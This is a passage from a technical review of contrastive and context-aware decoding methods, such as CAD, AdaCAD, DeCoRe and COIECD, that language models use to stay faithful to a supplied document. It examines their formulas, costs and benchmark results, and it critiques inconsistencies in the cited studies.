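In guidance for text, the context-free run omits the question as well as the document. Sanchez and colleagues start this run at the last token of the prompt, so the subtraction favors words that fit the question as well as words that fit a document. This makes it a less precise measure of grounding. Guidance can also lower accuracy when there is no document. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answered from memory, guidance at α = 0.5 lowered the accuracy of all four LLaMA models, with LLaMA-7B falling from 56.0% to 52.7%.

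They also tried two prompts that both included the user's message and differed in little more than a word. One had a chatbot's default instruction to "write an appropriate response", and the other had an edited instruction asking for, say, a sad response. In a blind comparison at w = 3, people judged the guided output better at following the edited instruction 75% of the time, and it was no less relevant to the user's message. This is the cleanest version of the idea because almost nothing except the requested change can affect the ratio.

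Coherence boosting keeps only the last k tokens in its context-free run, so nobody has to decide which part of the input is the context. With k around ten, Whitammer and colleagues raised the LAMBADA accuracy of a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 from 57.3% to 73.5%. They also counted tokens that depend on distant text, defined as those that GPT-2 gives a probability of at least 20% with the full text but under 5% with only the 20 preceding tokens. These tokens make up 4.03% of human-written web articles and 3.62% of text generated with top-p sampling. Subtracting a 32-token run at a strength of 0.05 raised the share in generated text to 3.98%.

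### Matching the topic, the format or the document

An empty prompt gives the context-free run no information about the text's subject, so the subtraction misses errors that are typical of that subject. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an article in which a business group expects many Scottish firms to have a successful 2017. The method of van der Poel and colleagues produced a summary in which the group "issued a warning about the outlook". Warnings are common in economic news, but without any indication that the text is about economics, the language model gives them a low probability, so there is little to subtract.

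Chae and colleagues therefore extract three keywords from each article, here "Economy, Businesses, GDP", and put them into both prompts. The second run uses a smaller model based on GPT-2. With the keywords, the summary in this example correctly reported an expected "successful" year. Across 11,333 XSum articles the gain was slight. AlignScore was 60.02 with ordinary beam search, 60.09 with the method of van der Poel and colleagues, and 60.78 with keywords, while ROUGE-L fell from 35.90 to 35.81. Using random words from the article instead of keywords gave an AlignScore of 60.47, so topic information may account for less than half of the improvement over the earlier method.

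Chae and colleagues checked 500 summaries by hand and found errors in 46.4%. In about half of the faulty ones, the keywords had not captured the article's subject. Some of the others were vague because the subtraction had penalised keywords that belonged in them. In general, putting more of the article into the second run makes the subtraction also lower the scores of words that the article supports.

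Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, replace the relevant passage with an irrelevant one. They use three runs, one with the right passage, one with the wrong passage (p_irr below) and one with only the question:

log q = log p_0 + w · (log p_c − log p_irr) + constant

At w = 1, the fixed setting, the rule can be rearranged to p_c · (p_0 / p_irr). If an irrelevant passage had no effect on the model, p_irr would equal p_0 and the rule would be ordinary decoding. The correction therefore reflects only how an irrelevant passage changes the answer, for instance by distracting the model or changing how it phrases its replies. In the other setting, w changes at every step. It equals the top probability in p_c, unless the question-only run is more confident, in which case it is one minus that run's top probability.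 Since w never exceeds 1, a confident prior keeps much of its influence, whereas CAD reduces the prior's influence.

The exact match scores below are for Llama 2 70B. The passages for NQ and TriviaQA came with the datasets, while a search system retrieved those for PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure entities.

| Decoding | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with passage | 56.07 | 76.07 | 42.70 |
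| CAD, α = 0.5 | 47.53 | 31.36 | 33.05 |
| Irrelevant passage, w = 1 | 58.86 | 78.38 | 42.59 |
| Irrelevant passage, changing w | 55.24 | 81.70 | 44.30 |

Neither setting beats ordinary decoding on all three datasets, and in later comparisons Zhao and colleagues use whichever setting did better in these results, which makes the method look better. The CAD figures come from their own implementation, because Shi and colleagues had not yet released theirs. A fall from 76% to 31% on TriviaQA is suspiciously large, and the table lists the same CAD score on that dataset, 24.51, for two quite different models, OPT 66B and Llama 65B.

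The choice of irrelevant passage mattered less. The passage most unlike the relevant one worked best, but on NQ a fixed, meaningless text with its words in random order still scored 57.17, above ordinary decoding. This is consistent with the third run mainly correcting for the presence of a passage in the prompt, whatever the passage contains.

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same prompt for both runs but disables some of the model's attention heads in the second. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. Some of them, known as retrieval heads, specialise in copying from the input. To find them, Gema and colleagues hide a sentence in a long text and record how often each head copies it correctly. The second run sets the output of the best-copying heads to zero. It still has the document and the other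 heads, so it can pick up the subject and the gist. The subtraction lowers whatever the model can predict that way and amplifies something close to literal copying. The strength of the subtraction at each step is the entropy of the intact model's prediction.

With Llama 3 8B, CAD did better than DeCoRe where the passage contradicts the model's memory. It raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 60.6% to 74.2%, while DeCoRe reached 66.1%. On unaltered NQ passages, DeCoRe scored slightly higher, at 70.7% against 69.8% for CAD and 69.7% for ordinary decoding. A plausible explanation is that deleting the document exposes the model's own answer, which must be suppressed when it conflicts with the passage, while a run that still has the document may already favour the passage's answer. Gema and colleagues didn't run CAD on MemoTrap, saying it has no separate context, although its instruction can serve as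 one.

### Both runs continue the same answer

In all of these designs, the program appends each chosen token to both inputs. If each run generated its own answer, one might be predicting a verb while the other was predicting a number, and the ratio between their predictions would be meaningless. The tokens' PMIs also add up to the PMI of the whole answer only if both runs condition each token on the same earlier tokens.

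The drawback is that the context-free run soon receives information about the article through the summary itself. Suppose an article about Zac Goldsmith raises the probability that a summary opens with "Zac" from 0.001 to 0.3, which is a PMI of 5.7. "Zac" is then added to both inputs, and the context-free run might give "Goldsmith" a probability of 0.6, against 0.99 with the article. The PMI falls to 0.5. As the summary includes more material from the article, the context-free run's predictions move towards those of the with-context run, and CAD moves towards ordinary decoding.

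Often this is harmless, because the model is completing a name it got right. The two runs also still differ where the article contradicts the prior. If the article were about a different Zac, the context-free run would still give "Goldsmith" a high probability, and CAD would still penalize it. But CAD can also penalize a correct name when it is repeated. Once the summary has mentioned Goldsmith, the context-free run's input contains no other person, while the with-context run's input includes everyone in the article, so the ratio for a second "Goldsmith" can fall below 1. Mistakes spread through the summary in the same way. If it includes "Nigel" by mistake, both runs condition on that name, and the subtraction can't remove it.

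Coherence boosting partly avoids this because early words of the answer drop out of the second run's input after k tokens. The question is also missing from that input by then, unless the program adds it back.

### The price of a second run

Contrastive decoding requires a second pass through the network for every token of the answer, and Sanchez and colleagues say that guidance almost doubles the computation. CAD adds much less when the document is long, because the context-free run leaves the document out. For a CNN-DM article of 781 tokens, an instruction of 10 and a summary of 56, the with-context run processes 847 tokens and the context-free run 66, so CAD adds about 8% to the number of tokens processed. DeCoRe needs the document in both runs, so it processes all 847 tokens twice. The method of Zhao and colleagues uses two passages and a bare question, and they report that decoding takes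 about three times as long.

The context-free run adds time mainly while the model generates the answer, because a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but must produce an answer one token at a time. Putting both runs in one batch can reduce the added time. Much of the time for a single token goes into moving the network's weights from memory to the processor, and a batch of two needs only one such transfer. Batching helps most when there is a single user. On a busy server that already fills its batches, each CAD request takes two places, which could have served two people.

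Each run also needs its own cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. CAD's second cache is small because it covers only the query and the answer. DeCoRe's second cache is as large as the first because switching off heads changes the stored values in later layers.

To save computation, Gema and colleagues used a smaller model for the second run when decoding with Llama 3 70B. Accuracy on NQ-Swap fell from 79.8% to 75.9%, slightly below that of ordinary decoding. The model followed all the instructions in 61.4% of prompts, compared with 77.5% under ordinary decoding.

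If the context-free run doubles the computation, the same computation could instead run a model twice as large. Sanchez and colleagues compared the two options on nine benchmarks and concluded that a guided model generally does as well as an unguided one twice its size. The evidence for this is weak. Guidance was better on two benchmarks, the larger model was better on two, and the other five showed no statistically significant difference. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the options are equal, and the threshold of p = 0.01 made differences harder to detect.

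In their own scores, though, LLaMA-7B with guidance beats plain LLaMA-13B on only one of the nine benchmarks, LAMBADA. On science questions it scores 75.4%, against 91.1% for the larger model. The guided 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model does better, beating the plain 12-billion one on four of the nine. None of these benchmarks tests whether an answer stays within a supplied document, so they don't show whether CAD or a larger model would do that better with the same computation. Guidance does need less memory than a larger model, because both of its runs use the same weights.

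Access is often a harder limit than the extra computation. At every step, the rule needs both runs' probabilities over the vocabulary, but most commercial interfaces return only text or a short list of top tokens. When Whitammer and colleagues tested GPT-3, its interface returned only the top 100 tokens, which distorted their results at high strengths. In their dialogue example, "Natasha" ranked 3,358th in the short-context run, so a list of 100 would have omitted the value the subtraction needs. In practice, CAD is for people who run a model with downloadable weights themselves, or for companies that host one.

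### Doing without the second run

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, use a single run and examine the model's internals during it. Their method, DAGCD, builds on the finding that when LLaMA2-7B answered wrongly despite having the right passage, the correct token was among its ten most likely in 66% of cases but ranked too low to be chosen.

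DAGCD tries to detect this from attention weights, which show how much each head draws on each earlier token. A small classifier, trained on 100 examples, uses ten heads to decide which tokens in the passage the model is drawing on. The method turns their attention into a distribution U, keeps only tokens that are already in the model's top ten, and adds the result to the original probabilities:

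score = p_c + s · H_norm(p_c) · U

H_norm is entropy divided by its maximum, so the bonus grows with the model's uncertainty. The scale s is 2 for base models and 4 for chat models. H_norm averaged 0.36 for wrong answers, which at s = 2 gives a total bonus of 0.72 to distribute, enough to change most rankings.

DAGCD raised average exact match over seven question-answering datasets from 43.1% to 49.3% for LLaMA2-7B and from 46.6% to 59.5% for Mistral-7B. The chat versions gained much less, from 57.8% to 58.4% and from 57.0% to 59.0% respectively. These smaller gains are more relevant because most people use chat models. Huang and colleagues state that DAGCD has the same theoretical time complexity as greedy decoding, but they give no measured speeds.

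In these tests CAD did slightly worse than ordinary decoding on average, and on NQ-Swap it raised LLaMA2-7B's score only from 36.0% to 36.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the tripling that Shi and colleagues found for an earlier LLaMA. The second prompt may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues deleted the passage and also changed the instruction from answering "based on the given information" to answering "based on your internal knowledge", so their ratio reflects both the missing passage and the change in instruction.

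*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from watermarking, which marks machine-written text by slightly favouring a chosen set of tokens. Here the set is every token that occurs in the source. The method has three forms. The static form adds the same fixed amount to the logits of all these tokens and needs no context-free run. The context-aware form sets the amount according to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the runs with and without context. The token-aware form does this too, then gives more of the bonus to tokens that attract attention or resemble the rest of the source. The context-aware and token-aware forms need only one context-free prediction per answer, made before the first word.

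The static form took 1.38 seconds per CNN-DM summary, the context-aware form 2.00 and the token-aware form 10.39. Zhang and colleagues give no times for CAD or ordinary decoding. They estimate the operations each method adds per step, but their figure for CAD is about 0.001% of the operations in one pass, so it can't include the second pass.

With Llama 3 8B on XSum, the static form had a FactKB score of 66.3 against 45.8 for CAD, though its ROUGE-L was about half a point lower. The context-aware form did hardly any better, at 66.9, so there is little reason to compute even one context-free prediction. Human raters also rated the method more faithful than CAD, 4.31 to 3.82 out of 5, but they judged only the slow token-aware form. The main comparisons leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much any of the forms improves on it.

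DAGCD and static boosting can raise only tokens that appear in the source. Neither would help with the Argentina question, because the article never contains the word "Three". CAD can raise that word because its ratio reflects any effect of the article on the prediction, including an inference. Static boosting also raises every word of the passage equally, whether or not it answers the question. On NQ-Swap with Llama 3 8B, static boosting reached 34.9%, compared with 58.5% for CAD.

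## Why hallucinated tokens should lose probability, and whether they do

Subtracting the context-free prediction can make text more faithful only if ungrounded tokens get more of their probability from the prior than grounded tokens do. The two main explanations of why they would are that the model defaults to common words when its predictions are uncertain, and that it assigns high probability to something it learned in training that the document contradicts.

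### Uncertain models and confident memories

van der Poel and colleagues propose the fallback explanation. Earlier studies of other language tasks had found that models put too much probability on words that are frequent in their training data, especially when the input is of a kind they have rarely seen. A summariser may do the same when the article gives it no clear lead on the next word. Chae and colleagues narrow this to the article's topic. They cite evidence that summarisers follow a template for each topic and fill it with words that are frequent in that template, whether or not the article supports them.

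Shi and colleagues illustrate the memory explanation with Argentina's World Cups. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) state it as a conjecture about answers based on retrieved documents. If the documents are relevant, correct and sufficient, an answer is more likely to be a hallucination when the model draws much more on its internal knowledge than on the documents.

When the model makes a mistake by falling back on common words, it should be uncertain, with high entropy in the with-context run. A strong memory can instead produce a wrong token at low entropy, so a rule that subtracts only at high entropy may miss these errors.

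Both explanations require the wrong token's lead over the right one to be larger without the context than with it, as it is for "Two" over "Three". Subtraction can correct a wrong first choice only if this condition holds, according to the reversal formula of Jiang and colleagues.

An error usually meets this condition when the model has a strong memory of the wrong answer. It does so less reliably when the model falls back on common words, because the right word may be common too. Suppose a model summarising a court report gives "four years" a higher probability than the correct "seven years". Both are ordinary prison sentences, so the context-free run may give them similar probabilities, in which case the subtraction would barely change the gap between them.

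### Errors the subtraction cannot reach

When a model misreads a document, the wrong token comes from the document, so the subtraction tends to favour it. The summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London may be such an error.

CAD can even cause a misreading. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, gave Qwen3-8B a passage about the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team and asked how many games in a row it had won. The passage mentions the team's "two longest winning streaks" and says the longest was 111 games. Ordinary sampling gave the right answer, 111, but CAD answered "two". Both numbers are in the passage, but the passage presumably raised the probability of "two" by a larger factor than that of 111.

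Combining facts wrongly is a similar problem. If an article gives one company's profit and another's losses, a summary that swaps them uses only words the article supports. The error lies in how the with-context run connects the words, and the context-free run has no information about that. Chae and colleagues checked 500 summaries by hand and found 57 that had suitable topic keywords but got numbers, names or statistics wrong. Another 55 had other faults, some because the article contained several pieces of information that were hard to fit into one sentence. The researchers didn't trace each error to its source, so some of the wrong names may have come from the prior.

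The subtraction can also favour outside knowledge that the document prompts the model to recall. Without the article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", a model is unlikely to begin a summary with "Jean-Claude", but with the article it may well supply the first name from its training. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.3, to use invented numbers, the ratio is 3,000, even though the article doesn't contain the first name.

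### The 2022 test on individual tokens

van der Poel and colleagues tested the fallback explanation directly. Their rule, conditional PMI decoding, subtracts only when the with-context run is uncertain:

score(y) = log p_c(y) − λ · log p_0(y) if H(p_c) ≥ h

score(y) = log p_c(y) otherwise

They used the 500 human-written XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked unsupported content. Two summarisers scored every token of these summaries, with and without the rule. One was a transformer (the standard neural network design for language) trained only on XSum, and the other was BART, which was first trained on a large body of general text. This method shows how the rule affects tokens known to be ungrounded, but journalists wrote these tokens, and the summarisers might never have produced them.

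Entropy was higher at the first token of an ungrounded span than at grounded tokens. According to the main text, it averaged 4.20 against 3.69 for the small transformer and 3.12 against 2.39 for BART. A table in the appendix swaps the two models' figures. The main text is probably right, because a well-calibrated model's average entropy should be close to its average −log p_c over the text. For grounded tokens, that average was 3.58 for the transformer and 2.15 for BART.

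The appendix also seems to swap two rows. For one model, it gives an average of 3.69 for all ungrounded tokens, but 4.20 for the first tokens of spans and 3.74 for the later ones. An overall average can't be lower than the averages of both its parts. These slips don't undermine the finding that entropy rises at the start of a span, which holds for both models in either version.

The rule changed the average scores as follows.

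| Tokens | Small transformer | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| All ungrounded | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| First in an ungrounded span | −0.55 | −0.13 |
| Later in an ungrounded span | −0.50 | −0.07 |

With the small transformer, ungrounded tokens lost more probability than grounded ones throughout the span. With BART, the better summariser, only the first token of an ungrounded span did. The typical first token lost 12% of its probability (a change of −0.13 in log-probability), and the typical grounded token lost 7% (−0.07). The gap of 0.06 in log-probability is about twice its standard error.

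The effect probably fades after the first token of a hallucinated span because both runs then condition on that token, as with "Goldsmith" after "Zac". A small effect at the start could still help, because preventing the first token may prevent the whole span.

However, BART's result may come from the entropy switch rather than the subtraction. The rule is active more often at uncertain steps, and the first tokens of ungrounded spans are more uncertain on average. Suppose the rule lowered every token's score by 0.3 whenever it was active, whether or not the token was grounded. If it was active at 43% of first ungrounded tokens and 23% of grounded ones, the averages would be −0.13 and −0.07, as in the table. Separating the two effects would require comparing grounded and ungrounded tokens only at steps where the rule was active, and van der Poel and colleagues don't report that comparison.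 In Chae and colleagues' rerun with BART, the switch made almost no difference to faithfulness. AlignScore was 60.09 with the switch and 60.06 with the subtraction always on.

A more serious problem is that van der Poel and colleagues chose λ and h on the same 500 summaries, looking for values that gave first ungrounded tokens a low average score and generated summaries a high ROUGE-L. The −0.13 is therefore partly a result of the search, and testing whether it generalises would require new annotated summaries.

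The chosen thresholds were 3.56 for the transformer and 3.60 for BART. With natural logarithms, 3.6 is the entropy of a choice among about 37 equally likely tokens. In the Argentina example, the entropy with context is only 0.94, so this rule would leave "Two" in place. The chosen λ was 0.13 for the transformer and 0.66 for BART. The BART value may be a misprint for 0.066, since the first round of the search went no higher than 0.2. The difference is large, because λ = 0.66 ranks tokens as CAD does at α = 1.9, and λ = 0.066 ranks them as CAD does at α = 0.07.

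The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so subtracting λ · log p_0 can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. Yet some scores in the table fall, which implies that van der Poel and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to sum to one at each step, although the formula does not include this.

They also report how far tokens moved in the vocabulary ranking. With BART, first ungrounded tokens dropped by 552 places on average and grounded tokens by 275. But the reported ranks are inconsistent with the reported log-probabilities. A token ranked r-th can't have a probability above 1/r, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000, BART's average rank of 13,403 for grounded tokens would require an average log-probability of −2.9 or lower, but the reported average is −2.15.

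The rule's effect on newly generated summaries was mixed. For the small transformer, FACTScore, which uses a detector trained for XSum, rose from 0.155 to 0.167, while FactCC fell from 0.221 to 0.193. BART's scores moved in the same directions but by much less. van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because FactCC's classifier had been trained only on CNN-DM. That preference is reasonable, but the claim of better faithfulness then depends on one automatic score, without human ratings, and ROUGE-L fell slightly.

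Their example summaries are mixed too. In the article, a driver who admitted drinking hits and kills a man on a motorbike. With the rule, BART replaced "a man" with "a drink-driver", which the article supports. The small transformer wrote that the crash "killed a couple", although the article reports one death. The word "couple" appears in the driver's statement about "a couple of pints", so the subtraction may have favoured it even though the article used it in a different sense.

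### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this test on a newer text model, measuring how much the subtraction lowers the probability of grounded and ungrounded tokens. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) makes that comparison for models that describe images. For text, the closest evidence comes from work on detecting hallucinations and from a test on whole answers.

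Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, confirm that uncertainty is concentrated at the start of an ungrounded span. They used RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied documents and annotators marked for unsupported parts. Unlike the 2022 test, theirs therefore covers tokens that models produced. For three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral-7B, entropy separated first ungrounded tokens from grounded ones with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, meaning that a random first ungrounded token had higher entropy than a random grounded token almost 80% of the time (chance is 50%). For later tokens in a span, the figure was only slightly above chance. The result fits the fallback explanation, but Snel and Oh used only the with-context run, so it doesn't show whether a context-free run favours the ungrounded tokens.

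Yeh and colleagues' results fit the memory explanation. They replaced the retrieved documents with random ones and measured how far the model's next-token distribution shifted. It tended to shift only slightly when the answer was hallucinated, which suggests that the documents had little influence. But this measures only the size of the shift, and CAD also requires the document to have shifted probability from the wrong token to the right one.

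In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) show that comparing a model's runs with and without the documents reveals which tokens are ungrounded. They fed finished answers from RAGTruth to Qwen3-8B in both conditions and trained a classifier on the difference in the model's internal state at each token. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91, while the token's probability in the run with documents, used alone, gave 0.47, no better than chance. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples and used the whole internal state, whereas CAD uses only the ratio of two probabilities. Furumai and colleagues also found that grounded tokens can seem unaffected by the documents when earlier words of the answer already contain the relevant fact.

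Lee and colleagues tested CAD at α = 1 on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. They grouped questions by whether the model's answer without CAD appeared in the passage. On passages edited to contradict common knowledge, CAD raised the average score by 7.8 points, and all of the gain came from questions where the answer without CAD was not in the passage. On unedited passages, CAD's effect on those questions raised the average by 1.3 points, but its effect on questions where the answer without CAD was in the passage lowered the average by 3.4 points.

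The losses were largest when the model could also produce the answer from memory, as expected from CAD's formula, which penalizes tokens that are likely without the passage. Lee and colleagues measured the losses in F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the reference. CAD lowered F1 by 3.0 points when the model gave its answer a probability below 1% without the passage, and by 7.4 points when that probability was at least 50%, even though answers in the second group were the most accurate before CAD.

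Agreement with the model's memory explains only part of the damage. Among correct answers that appeared in the passage, CAD spoiled 15.1% when the model also answered correctly without the passage and 11.5% when it didn't. CAD also made some answers less grounded. On unedited passages, it changed 18.5% of the answers that were in the passage, and 41% of these changes produced an answer that wasn't in it. The check matches exact words, so a few of the new answers may be paraphrases.

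## Settings that control the strength of the subtraction

In the Argentina example, greedy decoding produces "Three" at any strength from 0.12 to 1.15. For a real question, CAD users don't know this range in advance, and it changes from one token to the next. They can either pick one strength for a whole task and add a filter against noise, or use a rule that computes a new strength at every step.

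### One strength for every token

Shi and colleagues used a strength of α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, where the model has to override what it has memorised. When they varied the strength, 0.5 beat ordinary decoding on all three datasets they tried, and higher values helped further on the conflict tasks. CAD's gain on those tasks grew with model size, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, but in the coherence-boosting experiments larger models needed a smaller strength. These results can both hold because a larger model makes better use of distant text but also has more memorised facts to override, so model size alone is a poor guide to α.

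Jiang and colleagues tested more closely spaced values of α on later models. For each model, they took 400 questions that it answered wrongly from memory and 400 that it answered correctly, and supplied each with a passage containing the right answer. The scores are exact match, and α = 0 is ordinary greedy decoding.

| Model | Memory | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
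| Llama3-8B | wrong | 59.5 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 26.8 | 21.8 |
| Llama3-8B | right | 64.8 | 41.5 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | wrong | 91.3 | 90.8 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| Mistral-7B | right | 82.8 | 83.8 | 73.3 | 47.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong | 89.5 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 38.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | right | 86.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 49.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama2-13B | wrong | 86.5 | 85.3 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 66.0 |
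| Llama2-13B | right | 93.8 | 92.0 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 72.5 |

Only one of the 32 CAD scores beats ordinary decoding, by four questions out of 400. Part of this follows from the algebra, since extrapolation can't improve a greedy choice that is already right. Overlong answers also lower exact match. But F1, which gives partial credit, fell as well, from 70.8 to 41.1 for Llama3-8B on the questions it got wrong from memory.

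In the sweep, the fixed exponent that worked best for Llama3-8B across both kinds of question was w = 0.75, which is below 1 and so mixes in some of the context-free run. Llama3-8B scored 70.5 and 81.8 at this setting. The same setting lowered the other three models' scores by 15 to 25 points on the questions where their memory was wrong.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found instead that a strong subtraction worked best. In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, they tried α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with Llama2-7B, and 1 was best for every method they compared. Their test set, ConflictKG, mixes passages written from true facts with passages written from altered ones. GPT-4o judged the answers, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence could still count. The scoring probably explains some of the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues, and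 the choice of model explains some too. On the unaltered passages, CAD at α = 1 raised Llama2-7B's score from 78.1% to 82.0% but lowered Mistral-7B's from 75.9% to 22.9%.

### The plausibility cut-off

The plausibility cut-off (β) keeps a token only if

p_c(y) ≥ β · max_v p_c(v)

and gives every other token a probability of zero. It comes from contrastive decoding, where it removes tokens such as "NetMessage". In logits, a token survives if its with-context logit is within log(1/β) of the highest one, which is 2.3 for β = 0.1.

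The most likely token in the Argentina example has a p_c of 0.5, so β = 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.05. The noise token is removed because its p_c of 0.01 is below that threshold. The table shows the effect of different values of β at α = 1.

| β | Tokens left | Probability of "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two, Three, The, noise | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | Two, Three, The | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | Two, Three | 0.84 |
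| 0.9 | Two | 0 |

With β = 0.1, greedy decoding also writes "Three" at every α above 0.12, because no remaining token has a higher PMI.

The last row shows the drawback of a high β. As β approaches 1, only the with-context run's most probable token passes the cut-off, so sampling becomes greedy decoding with the context and α no longer matters. The same happens at any β if the top token's probability is above 1 / (1 + β), which is 0.91 for β = 0.1, because the other tokens together have too little probability for any of them to pass. The cut-off therefore protects steps where the model is completing a name correctly, but it also protects a memorised answer so strong that the article barely lowers its probability.

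The cut-off can also remove a correct answer. In the coherence-boosting experiments, the correct word "metre" had a full-context probability of 0.6%, so a cut-off of 0.1 times the top token's probability would have removed it if the top token had a probability above 6%.

The original CAD rule has no such filter. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added one to the text guidance they used to try to make chat models follow their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives. For the contrast, they ran the model a second time without the system prompt. With β = 0.1, guidance improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most of their tests, but did little for a version they had already trained to follow such prompts. The filter contributed only modest gains. A chat model may put less probability on noise than the base models in many CAD tests, which would leave the filter less to remove.

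### Temperature and top-p

Temperature (T) divides the combined logits, so sampling from CAD draws tokens in proportion to

[p_c(y)^(1+α) / p_0(y)^α]^(1/T)

The strength α alone determines the order of the tokens, but α and the temperature T both affect how sharply the distribution favours the top tokens. Setting T = 1 + α cancels the sharpening CAD adds. At α = 1 and T = 2, the probabilities are 0.41 for "Three", 0.32 for the noise token, 0.18 for "Two" and 0.09 for "The".

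Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably reduce the noise token's probability. At α = 1, where "Three" ranks first, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 cuts that probability from 0.33 to 0.27. At α = 1.5, where the noise token ranks first, the same change raises it from 0.74 to 0.91.

It matters whether top-p is applied before or after the subtraction. Shi and colleagues apply it after, which can keep the noise token. With p = 0.9, filtering p_c before the subtraction would keep only "Two" and "Three". A plausibility cut-off makes the order less important. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, "Three" and "Two" have a combined probability of 0.96, so top-p then drops "The".

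With greedy decoding, differences in sharpness don't affect a comparison between methods. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) used it for every method in *AdaCAD* after finding that it beat top-p sampling on CNN-DM.

### Letting the divergence set the strength

A fixed α applies equally to a token where the article contradicts the model's memory and to one where they agree. The entropy threshold of van der Poel and colleagues switches the subtraction on and off, and later rules adjust it continuously. AdaCAD sets the strength at step t to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs:

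α_t = JSD(p_0, p_c)

The divergence is scaled to range from 0 to 1, so the rule is close to ordinary decoding where the runs produce similar distributions and close to CAD with α = 1 where they share no likely tokens.

One step on the four-token example goes as follows.

1. The average of the two runs is 0.65 for "Two", 0.25 for "Three", 0.095 for "The" and 0.005 for the noise token.
2. The KL divergence from this average is 0.059 for the with-context run and 0.079 for the context-free run. Their mean is 0.069, and dividing by log 2 gives α_t = 0.10.
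3. Multiplying each p_c by its ratio to the power 0.10 gives 0.477, 0.459, 0.089 and 0.016.
4. Dividing by the total, 1.041, gives "Two" 0.46, "Three" 0.44, "The" 0.09 and the noise token 0.02.

AdaCAD comes close but still answers "Two", since this question needs a strength of 0.12. The failure follows from using the divergence to set the strength. When memory dominates, the with-context run looks much like the context-free run, so the divergence is small when the model needs a large correction. Suppose only two tokens mattered, and the article moved the probability of "Two" from 0.95 to 0.70 and that of "Three" from 0.05 to 0.30. Correcting the answer would take a strength of 0.40, but AdaCAD would supply 0.09. The divergence is largest when the article has already changed the model's top answer, and in that case greedy decoding follows the article without any correction.

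A related problem arises with long outputs. The divergence tended to be low at the start of a summary, perhaps because models open with generic phrases, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum α_t of 0.3. They chose this value to match the highest divergence they saw on questions without conflict. With this minimum, the example gives the right answer, with "Three" at 0.52 and "Two" at 0.37. But the α for summaries is then a hand-picked 0.3 that the divergence can only raise.

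In the original tests, AdaCAD averaged 2.4 points above greedy decoding and 14.2 above CAD across the models and six question-answering datasets. Where passages contradict the model's memory, its gain over greedy decoding was smaller than CAD's. On NQ-Swap, for example, Llama3-70B scored 55.7% with greedy decoding, 70.1% with AdaCAD and 81.3% with CAD. When Jiang and colleagues reran AdaCAD on NQ, it scored 2.4 to 3.3 points below greedy decoding for three of four base models and 1.3 points above it for the fourth.

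Some of AdaCAD's 14-point lead over CAD comes from subtracting less, because Wang and colleagues ran CAD at α = 1 on all the question-answering datasets, including those with little conflict. A weaker fixed strength makes for a fairer comparison. On the questions in the sweep above, CAD at α = 0.25 came within 1.3 points of AdaCAD for Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B. AdaCAD kept a lead of 4 to 9 points for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though it still scored below greedy decoding for those two models.

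### Subtracting from some tokens only

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, use different strengths for different tokens within the same step. Their method, COIECD, starts from a finding that natural text stays within a narrow band of surprise. If a token's surprise under the article, −log p_c(y), is far from the entropy of the context-free run, H(p_0), they take this as a sign of conflict. The score is then

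log p_0(y) + α · PMI(y) for a token inside the band

log p_c(y) + α · PMI(y) for a token outside it

The exponent w is α for tokens inside the band and 1 + α for tokens outside it. With their setting of α = 1, tokens inside the band get ordinary decoding and tokens outside it get CAD at full strength.

To set the band, Yuan and colleagues put the difference −log p_c(y) − H(p_0) through a softmax and compare each token's result with the largest and smallest in the vocabulary. H(p_0) is the same for every token at a given step, and a softmax ignores shared constants, so the context-free entropy cancels out and the test depends only on p_c. With their setting of 0.25, a token counts as conflicting if its p_c is more than a quarter of the top token's and at least one other token also exceeds that threshold. A few of the least probable tokens also count as conflicting, but they rarely matter.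 If only the top token exceeds the threshold, it counts as free of conflict.

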